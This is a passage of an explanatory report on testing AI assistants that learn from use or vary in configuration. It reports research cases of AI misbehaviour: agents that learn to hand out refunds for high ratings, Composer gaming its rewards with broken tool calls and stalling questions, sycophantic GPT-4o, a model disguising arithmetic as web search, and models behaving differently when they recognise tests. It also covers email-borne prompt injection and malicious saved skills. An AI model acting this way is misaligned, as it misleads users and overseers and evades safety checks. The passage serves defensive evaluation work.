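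Long studies are slow and expensive, and collecting years of intimate conversations creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the product's role, with more evidence for a personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. The garden shop probably doesn't need a three-week trial. It could invent a dozen customer histories, including some about illness, debt and grief, and rerun its old test requests with each history in memory.

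## What changes when a system learns from its own use?

The garden shop's assistant can store lessons about its own work as well as facts about customers. After a few months it might save a note that offering a refund early ends complaints quickly, and then offer refunds to customers who only wanted to know when their bench would arrive.

An AI system can learn from use by saving lessons from past tasks as text and reading them before the next task. It can write or download new tools, or rearrange the steps of its workflow. Its developer can also use records of its work to update the model's weights.

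Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all of these in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They took self-improving systems that other researchers had built and compared the systems' safety before and after the improvement. The table gives their main results.

| What changed | What the system learned from | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored lessons (SE-Agent) | Real software problems | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
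| Workflow (AFlow) | Programming exercises | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, four models) | Coding tasks the model set itself | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% to 70.5% | 57.0% to 63.5% |
| Weights (SEAgent) | Computer tasks of rising difficulty | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

None of these systems trained on harmful examples, but the results need separate explanations because the experiments made quite different comparisons.

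### Lessons from fixing software

SE-Agent had the largest fall in refusals. It ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through 50 software problems in three rounds, summarising the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs, each preceded by these strategies. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another quarter of cases, the model neither refused nor fully succeeded.

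The lessons may not have caused the whole change. Before the learning, the prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, the prompt also told it to use the stored strategies to help complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not test that instruction with unrelated text in place of the lessons, so its contribution is unknown. Telling the model to treat the memories only as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, so the wording does matter.

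### The agent that learned to give refunds

Stored lessons can also lead an agent to get high ratings without doing what the ratings were meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

Shao and colleagues first tested this with 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw six past experiences, three successful and three failed, and then a new request. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the misleading experiences in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business, while no model gave an unsafe answer without them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot.

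The researchers wrote these experiences by hand, so the 60% figure measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often agents acquire one. To study that, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and its customers. After each round, the agent stored the request, its action and the rating it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests.

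The agent's safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request and had received a high rating. It learned the rule that refunds bring high ratings from this interaction.

The experiment shows that a single incident can be enough, but the paper plots one run with one model, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are. It is also unclear what the simulated customers rewarded, because the rating instructions in the appendix are for a sales scenario and give high scores only to an agent that lies about a drone.

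### Why periodic checks miss a sudden collapse

Periodic checks work best when safety declines gradually. If the share of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 2%, then 4%, the shop can see the trend and act before it reaches 10%. In the refund experiment, the first five checks gave no such warning because they came before the experience that changed the agent.

A long stable period is also weak evidence about the future if problems arise by chance. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of producing a misleading lesson. The chance of at least one in the next ten rounds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, whether the agent has just started or has completed 50 rounds without trouble.

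After a collapse, the harm continues until the next check. If the shop's assistant handles 200 conversations a day and the shop tests it every three months, up to 18,000 conversations could pass before anyone notices. If collapses are equally likely at any time, the average is half that. More frequent checks shorten the delay but can't prevent the first failures.

Even if the system answers all ten test requests safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 26%. The ten requests could therefore reveal a collapse in safety but not a small early change.

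### The follow-up on newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 40 handwritten cases on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across the 11 models, calculated from the published results. The last column shows the results with a safety reminder added to the prompt.

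| Field | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| Customer service | 0.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |

The problem persists in most newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories, but every other model gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the customer service cases once it had the memories.

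The first study found no unsafe answers without memories, but in this one, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of sales cases before they had any memories. Memory therefore explains less of the problem in sales than in customer service. The reminder was unreliable. It lowered GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left them at 100% in customer service, and it made two other models worse in sales.

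### Saved skills that repeat old harm

An agent can also save a procedure as a skill and follow it later in a different conversation. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings file to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. If somebody requests the standard set-up for a new project weeks later, the agent would send out that project's private file too.

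*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and six methods of turning experience into skills. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious. The researchers then deleted everything except the saved skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks in a new session.

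Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In the new session, they retrieved those skills in 19 combinations and caused harm in 15. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious tasks rather than from ordinary experience.

This is consistent with SE-Agent's results because the two studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent still refused harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues counted harm during harmless tasks. What an agent learns from ordinary work might weaken its refusals without making it dangerous to a customer with an innocent request.

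In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates did not remove the unsafe step.

Usefulness is a poor guide to the risk. Learning increased the share of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also increased the share of malicious tasks completed in 17. In tests with OpenClaw, checking each skill both when the agent saves it and when it retrieves it lowered harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version of the checks designed to preserve useful steps kept that share at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

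What an agent reads can also make it safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instruction files. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious commands. The attacks succeeded less often with all four models, though for two of them the difference was a single page. With Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Many popular Moltbook posts discussed security, which may explain the improvement.

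### Tools that an agent writes or downloads

Agents that write their own tools may reuse them in settings where the tools are unsafe. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

The researchers tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool, and the second was similar but had a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives the rate as over 76%, but the highest figure in its table is 76%.) The tool itself was faulty in about half of the unsafe cases. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly, so a security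 scan of the tools alone would have missed those cases.

Neither team showed how much of this risk comes from reusing tools. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before the agents started saving tools and 24% to 56% with saved tools. But they counted only cases in which an agent reused a saved tool, so the first rate had to be zero.

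Downloaded tools carry a different risk because they can contain hidden malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, made 371 test samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the samples and the worst 0.3%. But the prompt told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which made the hidden code easy to miss. When the researchers asked for a safety assessment first, two models refused nearly 70%.

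In the follow-up, the effect of a similar warning varied widely between models. The share of malicious projects accepted fell from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi K2. A company that relies on such a warning has to test it with its own model.

### A workflow that picks the most helpful answer

AFlow improves an agent's workflow by trying different arrangements of steps and keeping those that score best. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on programming exercises. In the best arrangement, the model wrote three separate answers and another step chose among them, which looked harmless.

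The choosing step tended to prefer detailed answers, which are more harmful than refusals when the request is for malicious code. The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests. If the three attempts were independent and the choosing step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The measured refusal rate was 5.6%.

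The close match doesn't prove the explanation. Attempts at the same request usually resemble each other, which would leave more refusals than the formula predicts, so other parts of the new workflow may have contributed to the drop. Still, a company could cause the same problem by hand if it generated several answers and selected the most helpful. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

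### Do tool libraries only grow?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's tool library gains abilities and almost never loses them, a pattern the paper calls a "capability ratchet". An agent keeps a tool that helps it finish tasks, even if the tool is dangerous. Tools that check inputs or ask for permission slow the agent down, so a process that rewards speed and completed tasks may gradually discard them.

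New tools can also create risks when combined with old ones. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable, but together they can leak private documents. Testing each tool separately doesn't cover these combinations, and their number grows faster than the number of tools. A library of 10 tools contains 45 pairs, and a library of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

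The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues have not measured how real libraries change over time. The ratchet depends on how developers design the system. They can set a size limit, reward safety as well as speed, or delete a tool after it causes harm. Mao and colleagues tested skill checks that include rules for retiring unsafe skills. When they removed these rules, agents retrieved unsafe skills in the new session in 17.3% of tasks, up from 8.7%.

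### When the weights change

In the Absolute Zero experiment, four models set themselves coding tasks, tried to solve them, and trained on the results. All four became less safe on each of the three general safety benchmarks. The two coding models also refused far fewer requests for malicious code, with refusal rates falling from 31.3% to 0.6% in one and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training of two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Periodic checks would therefore be more useful here than they were with the refund agent.

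Extra safety training afterwards repaired only part of the damage. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. These models were far from safe at the start, so the results may not apply to a commercial model with stronger safety training.

The models in this experiment trained on their own exercises, not on conversations with customers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay, continual learning from live use would leave safety testers without a fixed model to test. In its example, an institute tests model M, but people then use M′, M″ and later versions, so the institute's report would describe a model that no longer exists.

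The essay illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. CodeBot refuses to write attack software, and some users object that they are security professionals who need it. Many are telling the truth and are pleased when CodeBot then helps. If the training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot gradually learns to give in when people object, even though nobody has attacked it.

User satisfaction is a particularly bad signal of harm to other people. A criminal who asks for attack software and gets it is satisfied, while the victims never see the conversation and can't rate it. Collecting more ratings would not correct the error, because they would still come only from users.

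In another scenario, CodeBot learns how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, so an old test now understates its hacking ability. CodeBot might also learn to recognise formal test questions and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Federico Cassano gives some evidence for this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, where he discusses the training of a real coding model and says it can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently.

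A model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests, so more frequent testing is not enough on its own to assess its safety. A developer can keep its own test conversations out of the training data, but outside testers who use the public product can't be sure theirs are excluded.

The CodeBot scenarios are thought experiments, but an experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the concern about satisfied users. They trained models on the responses preferred by simulated users with biased opinions, and the models became less honest.

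### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-documented real case is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, although that model did not learn continuously. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal.

OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

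The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, where the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of the release checks. It decided to launch the update because users had responded well.

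The A/B test could not have corrected the training error, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model challenges a user who describes a bad plan.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It read early feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test results look good.

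### Products that retrain within hours

In January 2026, the Oxford essay described large-scale continual learning as still "pretty far by AI timelines". Something close to it arrived within weeks for at least one specialised product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live feedback and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026.

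Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or sending a dissatisfied reply, into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for serious losses in quality, and releases it if the results are good. In an A/B test, an updated version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

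Cursor still freezes and tests each version before release, so Composer is not the constantly changing model in the Oxford essay. But an outside tester would face almost the same difficulty. At full speed, Cursor would release 67 new versions during a two-week safety assessment. Small changes could also add up quickly, because twenty updates would take only about four days. Jackson and colleagues name a coding benchmark among their release tests, but mention no safety tests.

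Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began asking users questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

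Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to finish their work will notice it. This is reasonable for code that fails to run, but less reassuring for faults that users like, as with GPT-4o, or for harm to somebody else, such as a security flaw in a program that otherwise works.

Other companies use feedback in similar ways. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, writes that feedback from its live products directly drives its training runs, but doesn't say how often those runs happen. In November 2026, Microsoft added tools for using feedback to Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that a customer's experts can rate records of an agent's work, and the customer can use those ratings to improve the agent. Customers can also train some models on their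 own data by reinforcement learning.

In Foundry, each improved version becomes the baseline for the next, and the measurements can include safety as well as quality and cost. If the garden shop compared each version only with the one before, it could miss a slow decline in safety. Suppose it accepted any update that lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by no more than half a percentage point. After ten updates, the rate could be 5 points lower, even though each one passed. To catch this, the shop would also have to compare each new version with the one it first launched.

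## How can tests before release cover set-ups that nobody has chosen yet?

Suppose the garden shop can switch ten features of its assistant on or off. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible set-ups. Sending 300 test requests to each would take 307,200 requests, and an eleventh feature would double that. The shop can test only a few set-ups, so it needs a reason to believe that the results help predict how the rest will behave.

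### Six set-ups for ten features

Software engineers had this problem long before chatbots. One of their solutions, combinatorial testing, assumes that most faults appear when just a few settings are combined. A system with ten on-off features has 1,024 possible configurations. If combining two settings is enough to reveal the faults, testers can cover every combination of settings for any two features with only six set-ups.

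| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads incoming email | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Uses stored notes about customers | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Runs on the fine-tuned model | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| Searches the web | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| Has a large computing budget | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Accepts customers' photos | off | on | off | off | on | on |
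| Has the "keep every customer happy" instruction | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Pays refunds | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| Splits questions between model calls | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| Sends email without staff approval | off | off | off | on | on | on |

The six set-ups in the table contain all four on-off combinations of each of the 45 pairs of features. Every feature is off in set-up 1, which covers the case where both are off. Each feature is on in three of the other five set-ups, and two groups of three out of five must overlap, so any two features are on together at least once. No two features have the same group of three, so each is also on somewhere while the other is off.

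Dwyer and Stevens (2022) give this recipe in *Covering arrays*, part of the documentation for the mathematics software Sage. The survey *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits Kleitman and Spencer, and independently Katona, with working out the smallest possible table. Five set-ups can cover up to 4 on-off features, six up to 10, seven up to 15 and eight up to 35, so covering many more features takes only a few more set-ups.

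Each column of the table is a set-up, and the shop still has to send a full set of 300 requests to each one, or 1,800 in total.

### How many settings does a fault need?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this question in 1999. Its 2010 guide, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, collects data on six kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. A single setting or input value, or a pair of them, triggered 53% to 97% of the failures, depending on the software. Combinations of up to three triggered 74% to 99%, and no failure needed more than six. The 53% and 74% figures come from an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the faults.

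NIST warns that testing pairs of features can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. For example, none of the six set-ups in the shop's table combines reading incoming email, using stored notes and sending email without approval. With all three on, a stranger could email the assistant instructions to send out a customer's private notes. In total, 30 of the 120 possible trios of features are never all on together. NIST gives a table of 13 set-ups that covers every combination of any three features out of ten, still far fewer than the 1,024 possible set-ups.

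For stronger assurance, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends tests that cover all combinations of four to six settings, though it notes that these tests can still miss defects.

### Why this may fail for AI

Conventional programs contain explicit conditions, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300". In a sample of 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, NIST found that 94% involved only one or two variables, which may help explain why so few settings are enough to trigger most faults. A language model has no such explicit conditions, and its reply can depend on everything in its prompt at once. NIST's figures don't show how many features usually combine to cause a harmful reply.

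Pairs of features in AI systems do interact. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the instructions in the system prompt and the user's request for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a security task, and measured the share of true threats it caught. With neutral instructions in both, the model caught 52.8%. Stressing security only in the user's request raised this to 67.4%, and stressing it only in the system prompt raised it to 98.5%. Stressing it in both gave 85.7%. Adding the two separate gains would have predicted 113%, so part of the shortfall is due to the ceiling at 100%, but the ceiling can't explain the drop from 98.5% to 85.7%. A company that tried each change separately would have seen two improvements, while a table of pairs would have included the combination that did worse.

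Free-text instructions are harder to put in a table. The shop's table treats the manager's instruction as on or off, but managers can word it in countless ways, and the wording accounted for much of the difference in Voroshilov's simulation. Engineers test a continuous setting such as pressure by splitting it into a few ranges, but nobody has an equally good way to group all possible instructions so that one example can represent each group.

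The method works better for settings with a short list of possible values. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) used tables of pairs to sample the settings that control how a model generates text. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. Instead of all 24 orders, they used six that together put any three answers in every possible sequence. For several questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, changed its answer in at least half of the new orders.

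Because an AI system's outputs are random, a faulty combination may cause a failure only once in 1,000 requests, whereas a conventional program usually fails every time it meets such a combination. In the shop's table, only set-up 4 combines reading email with sending it without approval. If that pair caused one harmful reply per 1,000 requests, testing set-up 4 with 300 requests would have a 26% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Someone also has to decide which replies are harmful. NIST calls knowing the correct result the most glaring problem even for ordinary software, and an assistant's advice rarely has just one correct version.

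### Testing the strongest set-up

Another approach is to test the single most dangerous set-up that a user could plausibly build. If c* is that set-up and r(c) is the rate of harm in set-up c, the argument is that

r(c) ≤ r(c*) for every set-up c that anyone will use.

If this holds, testing c* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of all 1,024 configurations. If c* passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three would put that bound at 0.1% for the same mix of requests.

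Finding the upper limit of a model's abilities is called elicitation. Developers and government institutes use it mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says testers need to do this because prompts and tools can make a model more capable after training. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

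The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that these tests rely on substitutes. A team of experts stands in for every user who might try to get dangerous work out of the model. A modified model can also stand in for one that might deliberately do worse in tests than after release. The bound fails if some user is more skilful than the experts, or if the modified model can't do something that the original was hiding.

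It also fails when the strongest set-up changes. Someone may write a better scaffold a month after the test, and AISI's results with larger computing budgets show how much a model's performance could improve just because computing gets cheaper. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", so the company has to add a safety margin for what it didn't find.

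Finding the limit takes expert time, but it doesn't always take many tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that only averages need large samples. One successful attack shows that a model can carry it out. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because the next expert might succeed. In a small test, a person can also step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

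Harms that don't depend on ability may have no single worst set-up. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, memory made models more likely to help with requests about self-harm but sometimes less likely to give out private information. In Gringras's study, one scaffold made some models more sycophantic and others less. A company therefore can't assume that testing with everything turned on will find the worst case for every harm.

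A bad result is also hard to interpret. If the strongest set-up fails, the shop's everyday assistant may still be safe, and the shop has to test it separately to find out.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method that starts from what people already do, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

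OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes information that identifies the users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other models then label each reply for known kinds, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, OpenAI applies the same labels to real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

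Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims to have finished a task. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, got 7 right. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation got 20 right and the existing tests got 16.

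The simulation found it harder to beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

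Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after release. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the model was out but before looking at the results. They later corrected mistakes in the comparisons, including one that had favoured their method.

#### The calculator that pretended to search

The audit discovered only one new behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 after the model's release, and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

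The same habit later produced the worst forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

#### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. To see how recognisable the simulations were, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and had it classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests.

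This measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, which is different from noticing one while working. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They found such remarks in 0.007% of simulated conversations, 0.018% of real ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. On both measures, the simulations were much closer to real use than conventional tests.

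#### Tools that aren't there

Replaying a chat is easy because the model only has to write a reply. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may need to read files, search a database or send a message, and the files have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of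 the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of it.

The simulator probably works best when the new model does roughly what the old one did. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and a new danger may well begin with a step that no earlier model took.

#### What about set-ups that nobody has used?

The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. OpenAI left out ChatGPT Enterprise (its business product), conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the programming interface that other companies use to build products. So if the garden shop's assistant ran on GPT-5.4, none of its conversations would have counted towards the main forecasts.

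Replaying old conversations with a new feature switched on would help only partly. If the feature lets the assistant send email, for example, the old conversations contain few requests that would test it, because customers who knew the assistant couldn't send email didn't ask it to. They therefore can't be used to set a useful limit on the new failure rate. The researchers caution against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

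Each simulation also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to that reply or what effect months of such replies would have. Simulations can miss rare failures too. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

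Outsiders, who can't get OpenAI's conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Inventing users and changing one thing

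Testers can also invent users. They give the system each invented user's memories, past conversations, installed skills and permissions, then run the same requests before and after changing one component. PS-Bench used this approach to measure the effect of memory.

Other recent experiments also compare systems with and without a particular component. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares each memory design with a version of the same agent that remembers nothing. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the prompts and safety rules fixed and changes only whether the model has working tools for transferring money. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), simulated users reward risky shortcuts and penalise caution over three rounds, and the same tests run without this feedback for comparison.

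Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, argue that testers should also do the reverse, keeping the change fixed and varying the user. In their example, an assistant writes reports with a statistics tool. An update alters the tool's commands, and a new privacy rule bars details that identify people from the reports. A light user has nothing stored, so the assistant may fail once and recover. A heavy user has a saved note with the old command and a saved skill that still puts those details in the reports, so the same changes could break several tasks and cause a privacy breach.

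To measure this, Qian and colleagues propose a separate score for each user:

regression rate = tasks that worked before the change and fail after it ÷ tasks that worked before it.

If 10 of the 40 tasks that worked for a heavy user before an update fail afterwards, the failure rate for those tasks is 25%. A light user might have a rate of zero, so averaging the heavy user's rate with those of many light users would hide the problem. Qian and colleagues examined 15 published test procedures and found none that both applied the same change to agents with different stored histories and measured how the damage spread from one component to another. They propose a design of their own but have not yet run it as a full benchmark.

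Changing one component at a time shows what caused a failure, but it misses interactions. For the shop's ten features, this method takes eleven set-ups, one with everything off and one with each feature on alone, so no two features are ever on together. The table of pairs needs only six set-ups, and every pair is on together in at least one of them. But when set-up 4 fails, any of its six active features, or some combination of them, could be responsible. It makes sense to use the table to find failures and then switch features off one by one to find the cause.

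Testers can't try every combination of memory, skill, tool and rule, so Qian and colleagues suggest concentrating on the riskiest links, such as a stored note that affects a tool. Invented users may also differ from real ones in ways that matter, so Qian and colleagues say testers should eventually check the profiles against records from real users who consent.

### What each method would give the garden shop

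| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of pairs | Two features are enough to cause most failures | A full round of tests in each set-up | Failures that need three features; untested wordings |
| Strongest set-up | No user's set-up is more dangerous | Expert time | Later tools and scaffolds; harms with no single worst case |
| Deployment simulation | Future conversations resemble past ones | Private records and a realistic copy of the tools | New features and new kinds of customer; rare failures |
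| Synthetic users | Invented users resemble real ones where it matters | Writing and checking the histories | Interactions between changes; how common a failure is |

The shop could start with the six set-ups and add a seventh with all ten features on. The seventh would include the dangerous email combination and every other group of three features that are never on together in the table. Testing each set-up with 300 requests would take 2,100 requests in total. If every reply is safe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe replies is 1% in each tested set-up. The other 1,017 set-ups would have no statistical bound, and the shop would have to assume that a failure in any of them would also have appeared in one of the seven.

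The shop could use a random sample of its own past conversations as test requests, which would be more realistic than anything the staff made up. It would need a fake mailbox and a fake payment system so that mistakes during testing do no real harm. It would have to write the emails with hidden commands itself, because its assistant couldn't read email before and so has never received one.

The shop would find faults sooner by testing requests that look likely to cause trouble. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) asked an AI judge to pick tasks that an agent would probably fail, without running the agent first. On one set of programming tasks, 53.0% of the judge's choices exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random. But the shop would need a random sample to estimate how often customers will see a harmful reply, because a selection like the judge's contains too many hard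 cases.

The dozen invented customer histories would be most useful in the set-ups with stored notes, where the staff could run each request with and without a history. To test the worst case, someone with security experience could spend a few days trying to make the seventh set-up pay a false refund or reveal a customer's address. If they succeeded even once, that would be reason enough to keep requiring staff approval for payments and outgoing email.

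The shop can also reduce the number of configurations it has to test. If it locks five of the ten features and lets staff change only the other five, 32 configurations remain, and it can test them all with 9,600 requests. It would have to lock the wording of the instructions too, since a manager who can rewrite them freely can still create a set-up that nobody has tested.

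## How is a safety assessment kept current after release?

The garden shop can keep its safety assessment current after launch by repeating a cycle. It records the configuration it tested, watches how the assistant behaves and looks for changes. When it finds a change, it decides whether the change matters and, if so, tests again. It then approves the new version, restricts it or goes back to the old one.

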